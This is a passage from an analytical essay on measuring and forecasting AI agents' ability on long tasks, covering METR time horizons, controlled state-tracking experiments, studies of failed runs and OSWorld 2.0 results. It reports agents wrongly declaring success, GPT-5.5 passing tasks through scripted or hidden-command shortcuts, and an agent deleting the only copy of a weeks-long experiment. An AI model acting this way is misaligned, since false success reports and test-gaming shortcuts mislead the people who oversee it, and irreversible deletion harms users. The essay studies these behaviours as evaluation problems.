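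A rough calculation shows that such errors can hide a sizable effect. Suppose half of 150 tasks have a feature that lowers success by 20 points, and a grader mislabels one task in five. The measured difference shrinks to 12 points. If residuals typically vary by 30 points from task to task, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, or about 14 after correcting for 25 tests. The analysis would then report no significant effect, even though the feature lowers success by 20 points.

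After reading transcripts, the researcher speculates that agents do best on tasks close to their training data and on tasks where they can improve a score in small steps. GPT-5.4 may not be able to rate closeness to training data well, because companies don't publish most of what they train on.

### What one set of tasks can show

Both analyses show that models share some variation in performance that task length doesn't explain. METR found that when one model did better on a task than its length predicted, others tended to as well. The correlation between models was 0.73 for raw success rates and 0.40 after adjusting for length. Some of the remaining correlation must come from errors in the human completion times, which distort every model's residual on a task in the same way. The rest comes from task properties that affect all models, but the correlation doesn't show which properties those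 are.

Rating tasks helps identify predictive features, but both analyses can underestimate the effect of a feature that usually occurs in long tasks. They first fitted a curve to task length and then looked for features that explained what length did not. If long tasks are usually messy, the curve has already absorbed part of the effect of messiness. In a simple linear version of this procedure, if a feature's correlation with length is r, its estimated effect is only 1 − r² of its true effect. That is three quarters for a correlation of 0.5 and about half for 0.7. This lowers METR's estimate, while the choice of factors raises it, and nobody has measured which bias is larger.

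The mix of tasks matters for the same reason. In its March 2026 review of its methods, METR judged that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. With only about 230 tasks, whichever kind is common at a given length determines what counts as normal difficulty for that length. If most of the eight-hour tasks are optimisation problems that are easy for agents, an ordinary eight-hour task will look unusually hard.

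A feature must also vary across the tasks for its effect to be measurable. None of METR's tasks requires cooperation with another person, so no analysis of them can estimate how much that requirement would lower agents' performance. To separate the effects of features that usually occur together, researchers have to change one feature of a task and keep the rest the same, much as METR tried to do when it scrambled the file names.

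### Horizons in other domains

Domains differ from one another much more than METR's software tasks do. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time horizon measure to existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming, computer use and video, and to records of Tesla's self-driving software.

Most of these benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to infer horizons from scores. Where it had scores for easier and harder groups of tasks, it estimated both the horizon and the slope. Elsewhere it assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the published score. For example, if a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, a score of 50% implies a horizon of one hour, and a score of 62% implies two hours. The result depends on the assumed slope and on the human times, which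 for several benchmarks were rough estimates. Kwa based some of these estimates on how long he took to do the problems.

Software, competition mathematics and science questions had horizons between about 50 minutes and a little over three hours, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Each doubling took about four months at the time, so such tasks were roughly two years behind. Part of the gap came from inaccurate mouse clicks. The creators of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, found them in more than 75% of a sample of failures, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Much of the gap may therefore have come from poor perception and control rather than from length, hidden state or any other feature of the work itself. METR doubted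 that this could explain the similar gap on WebArena, where agents can read the text of a web page directly.

Self-driving was the exception on growth, with a horizon that doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in two years, compared with 64 if it doubles every four months. METR measured Tesla's software and counted an hour without the driver taking over as success on a one-hour task. Timing matters in driving and mistakes can be irreversible, but self-driving was also the only domain measured in real use, so the slow growth could reflect the difference between benchmarks and reality as much as anything about driving. The comparison is also limited because Tesla's software is not a language-model agent, drivers may use it mainly on easy roads, and METR thought that its competitor Waymo was probably far ahead.

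METR acknowledged that this difference could affect the whole comparison. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and people may tend to build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon. Witkin made the same objection more forcefully in the comments on Transformer, which ran his article. He argued that benchmarks can't confirm one another if they all use estimated human times and unrealistic tasks and AI companies train for them. This objection weakens the evidence that AI improves equally fast in all domains. It weakens the evidence for differences in level less, because shared flaws can't easily explain a 40-fold gap between benchmarks.

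A horizon from one domain can be a misleading guide to others, as an older example from chess shows. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that applies the same method to chess. It gives the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, and today's programs horizons of decades. The figures rest on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, but they would be implausible as measures of general ability even if they were somewhat off. Chess has perfect information, fixed rules and a clear winner, and a machine could become superhuman at it while being unable to do a simple task such as answering an email. At the other extreme, Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

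The time horizon isn't a useful measure in some domains. METR left out benchmarks where, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. In one set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths were one minute and 45 minutes, each doubling multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.15, compared with about 1.8 on METR's tasks. METR then tested another model on 3,000 questions for which it knew how much of each video was relevant, and found that the length of the relevant part had almost no effect either. A question about a long film may need no more steps of reasoning than one about a short clip.

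Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, o1's success rate had no significant correlation with how much the client had paid. Expensive jobs presumably take longer, and Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know why they weren't harder. These results show that a task can involve a longer video or a higher price without being harder for a model, but they don't refute METR's curve, because video length and price are only stand-ins for human time.

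### Surges or a gradual rise

If success falls steeply with task length, progress should feel sudden to anyone doing a particular job. With METR's slope of 0.6 and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, a task of fixed length goes from a 10% to a 90% chance of success in 26 months. If the slope is shallow, the same change can take many years, but it happens to tasks of all lengths at once. MIT FutureTech, which ran the most extensive test of this question, called the first pattern "crashing waves" and the second a "rising tide" in *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026).

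Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings of answers by 41 language models to more than 6,000 kinds of work task from a US government database of occupations. GPT-5 wrote short descriptions of specific cases of these tasks. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated each answer from 1 to 9 without knowing that an AI had written it, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. They also estimated how long the task would take a person.

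Models met that standard 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. Making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues give a figure of 1.08 for METR's data, which would reduce the same 60% to 34%. METR's fits for individual models are steeper still, at 0.6 per doubling of task length, or about 2 per tenfold increase.

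The slope varied by occupation, from 0.39 in personal care and service, the steepest, to statistically indistinguishable from zero in half of the 22 job families. Legal work had the lowest success rate, just under 50%, but no detectable slope, so whatever made it hard affected short and long tasks alike. The slope was 0.29 in computer and mathematical jobs, so METR's choice of software tasks can't alone explain the contrast with its results.

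Newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length. The best models succeeded on 60% of 90-minute tasks in spring 2024 and on just over 70% in summer 2025. Mertens and colleagues calculate from this trend that the horizon doubles every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than METR's. But success falls so slowly with task length that a small gain in success greatly extends the horizon. Raising success from 60% to 70% multiplies the length of task that a model completes 60% of the time by more than 40, compared with 1.7 on METR's slope. Doubling times are therefore comparable between domains only if the slopes are similar, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to report success rates. They expect models to succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030 if the trend continues.

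They considered several explanations for the difference from METR. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole difference. Analysing each model separately didn't produce steep curves either. They favour the explanation that the tasks themselves differ, since METR's mostly have definite right answers, while theirs are open-ended and draw on a wider mix of skills.

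The survey's format suggests another explanation. Each case was about 150 words long, contained all the information the model needed, and asked for an answer of no more than 700 words. The models wrote one reply and didn't act as agents. In a real job, much of a week-long task may consist of finding information, working with files, waiting for other people and correcting earlier steps, all of which the survey left out. A worker might say that preparing a safety plan takes a week and still accept a 600-word plan based on facts that someone else had gathered. Task length could therefore have little effect in the survey but a large effect on agents that have to gather those facts themselves.

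## Controlled experiments and the study of failed runs

Some researchers build small artificial tasks in which they can change one feature at a time, so that they can separate features that usually occur together. Others read through failed runs on realistic tasks to find where each one went wrong. The experiments can show that a feature causes failure, and the failed runs give some idea of how often similar failures happen in ordinary work.

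### Adding length alone

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that made a task longer without making any step harder. Each model was given a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no plan and no outside knowledge. Most models got the first sum right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

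Errors also became more frequent as a run went on, contrary to the constant-hazard model. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even when that record contained no errors, models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so the length of the text alone hurt performance. The more wrong totals the record contained, the worse the models did. This supports the explanation that agents drift because they continue a text that contains their own mistakes.

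Larger models were no less prone to this effect, but models trained to reason before they answer didn't show it. A forecaster who had tested only models without that training might have mistaken the effect for a basic limit of language models. Reasoning models could also do far more additions in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. A single change in training can therefore remove a severe weakness on one kind of task.

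In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened more realistic tasks in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They sometimes inserted necessary steps into a task, such as a permission check before a change to a file, and in other cases joined separate tasks into one. For example, one web agent had to report what customers thought of a brush and also find the totals of two orders. As tasks grew longer, success rates fell steeply in all four domains, almost immediately for websites and the robot arms and later for operating systems and databases.

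With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% on the shortest to 4% on the longest. If the four levels had combined one, two, three and four independent tasks, a 93% success rate on each task would have given about 86%, 79% and 74% at the higher levels, so the longer tasks must have been harder in some other way.

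A likely reason is that the agent never saw the results of its actions. It wrote its whole plan in advance, as a list of movements with exact positions, and the simulator carried it out. If a cube slipped on the second movement, the agent couldn't adjust the third. The steep fall is therefore evidence about planning without feedback, but most agents now work with feedback.

The sample was also small. Every reported success rate with the robot arms is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests nine tasks with three attempts at each. For websites and operating systems, Wang, Bai and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run, so part of the later decline may only mean that some of those first successes were lucky. Both models date from 2025, and METR's horizons had grown more than tenfold by late 2026, so these success rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

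### Adding facts without adding steps

A task can also become harder without becoming longer. Suppose an agent has to get through a building with four pairs of doors, and only one door in each pair will open. In the simplest building, a door opens if its switch is on. In a second building, a door opens only if its switch is on, the agent holds the matching key, the previous door is shut and the alarm is off. Both buildings take four correct choices to exit, but in the second the agent has to be right about four facts, rather than one, before each choice.

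If the agent's record of each fact is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any wrong fact leads it to the wrong door, the agent gets through the simplest building, with one condition on each door, with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. In the second building, with four conditions on each door, the probability is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. With six conditions on each door, it drops to 29%. All three buildings take four actions, so they would seem equally hard if difficulty were measured by the number of actions.

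In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment in three simulated environments. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a set order. In GraphNav, it finds its way through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it calls software tools that need the results of earlier calls. Song and Cai varied how many facts the agent had to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and how many conditions its actions depended on (1, 2, 4 or 6). They kept the limit at 40 steps and ran 100 attempts at each of the 16 combinations.

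The agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main runs, kept a written record of the situation. It read this record before each action and updated it afterwards. Because the simulator tracked the true state, Song and Cai could check at every step how much of the record was correct and whether the chosen action was possible.

In StatefulPuzzle, the agent always succeeded with 5 facts to track and never with 20 or more. In a finer scan, success dropped at about 14 facts. If every extra fact had added the same risk, and half the runs had failed at 14 facts, the agent would have succeeded in 78% of runs with 5 facts and 37% with 20. The real drop was much sharper, so independent slips can't explain it. In GraphNav, success fell as the number of facts or conditions rose. In ToolDAG, extra conditions lowered success even with only 5 facts.

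The drop may be so sharp partly because of the study's design. Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle for their main tests partly because a pilot had shown a large drop in success between neighbouring settings. Bigger puzzles may also take more moves to solve, so some of the effect of size may come from length and the 40-step limit. This objection applies less to the effect of extra conditions.

Near the drop, the agent's record usually failed before its actions did. Song and Cai counted the record as failed when, on average over a few consecutive steps, less than half of it was correct. Among failed runs with both kinds of failure, the record failed first in 71% to 78%, typically two steps before the first impossible action. In most of the others, both failed at the same step, and the action failed first in at most 3%. A single wrong fact can make an action impossible, so this threshold probably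 understates how far record errors precede impossible actions.

This order of events suggests that a faulty world model causes the bad actions, but doesn't prove it. An overloaded agent might fail at both tasks, with errors appearing in the record first. A better test would be to correct the record partway through and see whether the actions recover.

It is also unclear whether progress in AI raises the limit. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach it later, but their figures are mixed: about 10 facts for Llama 3 70B, 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini has a higher limit than GPT-4o although it is the smaller and cheaper version, and Haiku 4.5 has the second-lowest limit although it is the newest of the four. If leading models showed the same lack of progress, there would be a growth gap on tasks with many facts to track, but these four models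 are too small or too old to establish that.

### Stale notes and accurate records

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested whether better notes would keep agents from losing track of the situation. The agent was given four files, some of them locked, and had to archive the unlocked log files without touching a locked one. Occasionally a background job posted a notice that it had switched a file's lock, but the notice didn't include the new state. The agent had to work that out. For example, a file that starts locked and is switched twice is locked again. Every notice stayed in the prompt, so the agent always had the information it needed.

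Qwen3-8B, a small open model, broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning first, and in about 2% when it reasoned before each command. Also keeping its earlier reasoning in the prompt made little further difference over eight turns, but it cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7% over sixteen turns.

Notes could also do harm. In 75 cases, the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the background job then locked it. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of these cases, compared with 10 when Mouseli and Moayedi removed the notes. Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 errors to 21. In a repeat of the test, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence reduced errors from 26 to 13.

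Mouseli and Moayedi also gave the models an accurate table of every file's lock and location, which is close to correcting the record by hand. The table didn't help the way the models' own reasoning did. So even if wrong actions often follow a wrong record, an agent can still act wrongly with a correct one, because it has to apply the record when it chooses what to do. Much larger models may use such a table better, but nobody has repeated the test on them.

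Song and Cai's agent updated its structured notes after every action and still lost track. More elaborate systems may do better. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes agents that repeat failed actions and forget requirements on realistic long tasks, and proposes a memory system to prevent this. *StructAgent* (2026) adds a safeguard against false beliefs by changing its record of the task only after a separate check has confirmed the change.

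Such checks need something to check against. *Beyond Memory* (2026) argues that a similar system, which audits an agent's record of its progress, is less suited to tasks where progress consists of uncertain inferences. In the expense claim, a program could confirm that the agent had found a receipt for dinner, but not that it had correctly inferred who was there. External records may therefore help most on tasks that already have good feedback.

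### Hidden and moving objects

In *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, Wang and Li (2026) tested 15 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5, on simulated household tasks. In one example, a robot has to put a lipstick into a bag. In an easy version, the lipstick is in plain view. In a harder version, it may be in any of several drawers or may move while the robot works, although picking it up and putting it in the bag takes the same actions.

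Wang and Li measure this difficulty with three numbers calculated from the shortest solution to each task: how long the agent must remember a fact, how many actions it takes to uncover a hidden fact, and how many facts change during the solution. They call these the task-state horizon. They can calculate it before any agent attempts the task, so it is a feature of the task itself.

Wang and Li's comparison of predictors, however, mostly uses measures of how the agents behaved. Across scenes, success correlated only moderately with the number of actions in the shortest solution or the number of subgoals. On tabletop tasks, success had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of attempted actions that were possible, and on tasks that involved moving between rooms, it had a correlation of −0.71 with the share of repeated actions. Wang and Li conclude that managing state matters more than action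 count. But an agent that keeps repeating a failed action is already failing, so the share of repeated actions is partly a measure of failure itself. Forecasters also can't use these behavioral measures for a task that no agent has tried.

Changes to individual scenes are better evidence. Putting an extra obstacle in front of something lowered success rates by 10.4 percentage points on tabletop tasks and 4.4 points on indoor tasks. Moving an object to the wrong place, or undoing a step the agent had completed, changed success rates by less than 3 points. Hidden facts therefore seem to be a bigger problem for agents than changing ones. Some of this difference may be misleading, because objects were moved and steps undone only after an agent had made enough progress, which weak agents may never have done.

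Across all 15 models, success on unaltered tabletop tasks works out to about 28%, so the obstacle lowered it to about 18%. At METR's slope of 0.6, that drop equals about one doubling of the horizon, or less than four months of progress. The effect on capable models was probably larger, since seven of the 15 solved fewer than one task in ten and their success rates could not fall far. The agents also saw only the current view and their last 16 actions, so some of the difficulty came from a memory limit that a developer could remove.

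### What artificial tasks leave out

When Song and Cai add a condition or Wang and Li add an obstacle, they can attribute the drop in success to that change. But the size of the effect may not carry over to real work, where some factors could make it larger and others could make it smaller.

Real work can be easier because an agent often doesn't need to remember the current state of the task. It can list the files in a folder again or reload a web page. It may also know the situation from its training data, as with a common type of software project, whereas that data is little help with an invented puzzle that has arbitrary rules.

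Real work can also be harder because nobody supplies a list of the relevant facts. Song and Cai's agent did not have to work out what kinds of thing to track, nor did Mouseli and Moayedi's have to work out that only the locks mattered. An agent filling in an expense claim may have no indication that the company has already paid for the train ticket, and so no reason to check. A threshold such as 14 facts is also hard to apply to real work, because there is no agreed way to count the facts in an expense claim.

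The experiments therefore show that the number of facts and conditions in a task can cause failure, but not how much of the failure on ordinary tasks it explains. Some researchers study that question by labelling realistic tasks, as in the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, while others start from failed runs.

### Where realistic runs go wrong

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. An AI model drafted notes on each run, and two people then read the run and chose the final labels, which marked three moments. By step 7, half the runs had reached the error that decided the outcome. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never got back on track, and by about step 16, half had shown the first visible sign of trouble.

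Most of the decisive errors were false beliefs, with visible failure coming later, an order similar to Song and Cai's. The runs averaged about 35 steps, so the typical decisive error came early. That fits the falling hazard that Hamilton inferred from METR's success rates, though a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that the most frequent errors are often not the ones that cause failure. They collected 2,518 runs on software repair, command-line tasks and biological data analysis, and people marked where each run first went wrong. They also defined 88 categories of error in ten families. AI judges sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and command-line runs into these categories, ten of which never occurred.

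Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45% of the mistakes, but only 35% of these were new errors. The rest followed from an earlier mistake. If an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed, for instance, it may then issue ten invalid commands. A count of errors would include ten bad actions and one bad assumption, although correcting the assumption would prevent all ten. Reasoning and memory errors were more often new, at 69% and 74%. Reasoning or planning errors were the first mistake in 46% of the runs that went wrong.

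Only this broad contrast is reliable. Two AI judges agreed fairly well on the ten families, with a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the individual categories, kappa was only 0.30.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software repair, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. On the command line, the figures were 5% and 58%. This could be the effect that Sinha and colleagues produced on purpose, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely. But wrong steps would also cluster if some tasks were much harder than others.

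### Noticing mistakes and recovering from them

Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered from its first mistake if it still solves the task. By that standard, agents failed to recover in 69.5% of the runs where annotators could identify a first mistake, and in 38.5% the agent never noticed the mistake. These figures don't cover every kind of failure, since in about 43% of failed runs the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

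Recovery from mistakes varied greatly between domains. In software repair, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks. In command-line tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback that tests provide in software projects.

This supports Greenblatt's view that agents do best when they can check their own work. However, the command-line tasks may have been harder, and agents on a command line also get error messages. A fairer comparison would measure recovery on the same software tasks with and without the tests.

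Feedback helps little if agents ignore it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents sometimes changed their plans after a warning, but they usually kept the false belief behind the original plan, and no response completely removed the error.

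If these figures are right, many failures that seem to come from hidden state are failures to update a world model, because the agent could see the fact it needed. However, an AI model did all the labelling, and no person has checked a sample of it. The only comparison with human judgment is indirect. In runs that people had already labelled, the AI placed the origin of the error within one step of the decisive mistake 59% of the time.

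The same annotations suggest that restoring saved checkpoints would fix only some of the failures. Returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same error again.

As another remedy, Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to judge each step of a run and find the first mistake. The best of the six larger general-purpose models they tested identified the exact step in only 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed command-line runs. The researchers then let an agent attempt each task several times and used Scout to choose the most promising finished run.

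Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software-repair benchmark, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis. On METR's slope, the first gain equals a little over four months of progress, and each of the others equals less than one month. Error detection can clearly help, but these gains don't suggest it would close a large gap by itself.

Scout also does nothing about irreversible mistakes, because it only chooses among finished runs. Even a run with a perfect score may have done harm. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. A monitor could prevent such losses only by stopping the agent before it acts. Other decisive errors leave a little more time to intervene, typically about five steps in Zhao and colleagues' runs.

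## Benchmarks that label hidden state and timing

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies these difficulties in realistic office work. It labels the features of 108 computer workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

Agents see a desktop through screenshots and work with ordinary programs and copies of 31 web services, such as email, banking and team chat. In some workflows new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in some the agent can ask a simulated user questions. Every workflow has at least one of ten tags. The "implicit state" tag means that the agent has to work out a fact that neither the instruction nor any single obvious source gives. Other tags mark workflows with many items to track, conflicting sources, facts that change midway, or a screen that moves by itself.

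### An expense claim in 493 steps

One of the workflows is an expense claim. The user attended a machine learning conference and gave a talk at Stanford, and wants to be reimbursed for the conference fee, flights and accommodation. The agent has to follow the employer's guidelines, collect the evidence and submit the claim through an old-fashioned web portal.

Hidden state matters from the start. The guidelines give an account code for each type of expense. In a run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent read the codes at step 9 and started filling in the form at step 290, so it had to remember them for about 280 steps. The form also asks for an employee number and a cost centre. The instruction mentions only that an earlier claim contains the user's details, and the agent looked them up there at step 139.

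The amounts have to agree across several sources. One Airbnb receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee, $247.38 in tax and a total of $2,353.99. The agent has to match that total to a charge on the bank statement. An email that arrives during the work changes what the agent should do. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can settle, so the agent has to notice it, stop and ask.

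The agent gets little feedback at the end. The portal accepted the claim at step 492, although the agent had got the location for a daily allowance wrong and left some images out of the attachments. The agent earned 76% of the available credit.

None of the ten tags marks missing feedback, but it may affect most of the workflows. GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour of several models, and people checked its labels. According to those labels, GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly declared success in 83% of its own runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 80%. If nearly every workflow lets an agent stop early or wrongly declare success, the benchmark can't be used to measure how much missing feedback lowers success.

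### Strict and partial scores

At the benchmark's release in June 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes.

To complete a workflow, an agent must pass every one of its checks, which average 27 per workflow. Epoch AI reports this strict score in its chart of the results, but it also keeps a partial score, the average share of checks an agent passes. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%. If it had passed each check independently with that probability, it would have completed fewer than one workflow in ten million. The checks it passed must therefore be concentrated in certain workflows, with some entirely right and others badly wrong.

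If 20.6% of the workflows received full credit, the rest received an average of (54.8 − 20.6)/79.4, or 43%. Many of the failed workflows must therefore have been far from complete, although Yuan and colleagues describe strict completion as a hard "last mile".

The strict score is more useful when a single wrong field makes the result unusable, as with an expense claim that the accounts department would send back. But it magnifies grading errors. In a visa workflow, Opus 4.7 found that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, asked the user for a new certificate and submitted the application. It still lost credit because of a fault in the grading program. If 1% of checks had such a fault, about a quarter of workflows with 27 checks would contain at least one faulty check.

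Scores rose quickly over the summer. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a strict score of 31.4% and a partial score of 68.3% for Claude Opus 5, whose system card Anthropic published on 24 July 2026. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, ran that evaluation. Anthropic reported 41.7% and 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, which followed on 1 September, but it had changed some of the tasks and the grading. In its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for that model on the workflows that need no internet access, but no strict score.

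The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because both ran with maximum reasoning, several actions per step and a limit of 500 steps. The strict and partial scores both rose by 0.57 in log-odds, which is about one doubling of the horizon on METR's slope. Comparing the two scores is only rough, because a partial score is an average rather than a probability, but there is no sign here that agents are improving more slowly at finishing whole workflows than at earning partial credit.

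### Short workflows fail too

Yuan and colleagues grouped the results of four models, but not Opus 4.8, by how long each workflow takes a person. None of the four completed any of the 17 workflows that take more than 163 minutes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed one of the 21 workflows that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and about a fifth of the 70 shorter ones.

The limit of 500 steps might explain some of this. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Opus 4.7's partial score was 20% with a limit of 150 steps, 40% with 300 and 49% with 500, so it might have kept rising with a higher limit. But GPT-5.5 gained nothing between 300 and 500 steps, and it completed none of the longest workflows either. Longer workflows may also have more checks, which would make a strict score fall with length even if each part were no harder.

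The results on short workflows are more surprising, because Opus 4.7 completed only 20% of those under 45 minutes. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, has a 12-hour horizon, and on METR's curve a model with that horizon would have a 92% chance of completing a 45-minute task. Strict scoring and the difficulty of working from screenshots probably account for part of the gap, but length can't be what makes these workflows hard.

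### Scores by tag

Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest at inferring implicit state, tracking many items, resolving conflicts between sources and coping with changing environments. This would agree with the experiments in which extra facts and conditions made agents fail. But the raw scores by tag don't show it:

| Tag | Workflows | Opus 4.7: strict / partial | GPT-5.5: strict / partial |
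|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit state | 43 | 19% / 50% | 14% / 47% |
| Many items to track | 43 | 12% / 53% | 14% / 51% |
| Conflicting sources | 39 | 15% / 48% | 21% / 51% |
| Facts that change midway | 10 | 30% / 45% | 30% / 46% |
| Facts spread over several sources | 46 | 13% / 53% | 13% / 52% |
| Moving screen | 6 | 33% / 36% | 50% / 58% |
| Need to ask the user | 6 | 17% / 52% | 17% / 43% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 9% / 43% | 9% / 38% |
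| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 13% / 44% | 7% / 47% |
| Visual precision | 45 | 13% / 44% | 11% / 51% |
| All workflows | 108 | 14% / 49% | 13% / 50% |

On the strict measure, GPT-5.5 completed 6 of the 43 workflows with implicit state (14%) and 8 of the other 65 (12%). Opus 4.7 completed 19% and about 11%. Both models did slightly better on workflows with implicit state. Their lowest strict scores were for following tutorials and, in GPT-5.5's case, for editing media.

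Such averages can mislead because the tags overlap. A workflow has 2.7 tags on average, and the expense claim illustrates five of the ten difficulties. If an agent gets the daily allowance wrong, the failure lowers the average for every tag on the claim, including the one for changing facts, even if the agent handled the new email correctly. The benchmark also has no untagged workflows for comparison, so a workflow without hidden state has some other obstacle, such as a video to edit, which may be just as hard.

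An agent can also fail before it reaches the difficulty that a tag describes, or succeed by avoiding it. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the runs of three models and gave each tag on each workflow one of three labels. "Handled" means the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it. "Blocked" means it reached the difficulty and failed because of it. "Untested" means it never got that far, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut. For example, GPT-5.5 reached a passing score in Chrome's dinosaur game by inserting a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. The raw scores count this as a success on a task with a moving screen, but the label is "Untested".

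The labels are better evidence than the raw scores about why a run failed, and Yuan and colleagues treat them as their main evidence. But when a run contains several mistakes, someone has to judge which one caused the failure, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how often two people would agree. The labels support the view that hidden state is a common cause of failure in office work, but they don't show that workflows with hidden state are harder for agents than other workflows of similar length.

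Chance also has a large effect because the analysis covers one run per model. Even the overall score of 20.6% has a margin of error of almost 8 points, and the scores for rare tags are far less certain. Each model completed 3 of the 10 workflows with changing facts. An agent with a true success rate of 13% would complete at least 3 about one time in eight.

### Moving screens and changing facts

Timing dependence takes two different forms in OSWorld 2.0. In the first, the screen changes after the agent looks at it but before it acts. In one task, an agent has to book a suite at a Paris hotel while an advertisement drifts across the page. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the "Close" button and clicks there, but the button has already moved.

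Suppose the button is 30 pixels wide and moves at 50 pixels per second. A click aimed at its old centre hits only if it arrives within 0.3 seconds. An agent that takes five seconds misses the centre by 250 pixels, and one that takes two seconds misses it by 100. Acting faster doesn't help until the delay drops below 0.3 seconds, and thinking longer makes the miss larger unless the agent can predict where the button will be.

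Yuan and colleagues consider some of these tasks "structurally impossible" for agents that work from screenshots, but their own results include some successes. They labelled Opus 4.7 as having handled the advertisement. GPT-5.5 received full marks for getting around it: it searched the website's code for hidden commands and called them directly to open the checkout page. At least two of GPT-5.5's three successes on the six moving-screen workflows appear to be shortcuts of this kind.

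Whether a shortcut should count depends on what one wants to forecast. A customer who only wants the room may not mind a shortcut, but the owner of the website probably would. An agent's own slowness may not matter much when it can write a program that reacts for it, as GPT-5.5 did in the dinosaur game, but it can't do that on a phone call or in a crowded kitchen.

In the second form, facts change while the agent is working. In one workflow, an accountant's agent fills in purchase orders according to rules a manager posted in a team chat. Meanwhile, new messages allow an exception for a camera, raise the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and name a different supplier. An agent that correctly applies the original rules will still submit the wrong form.

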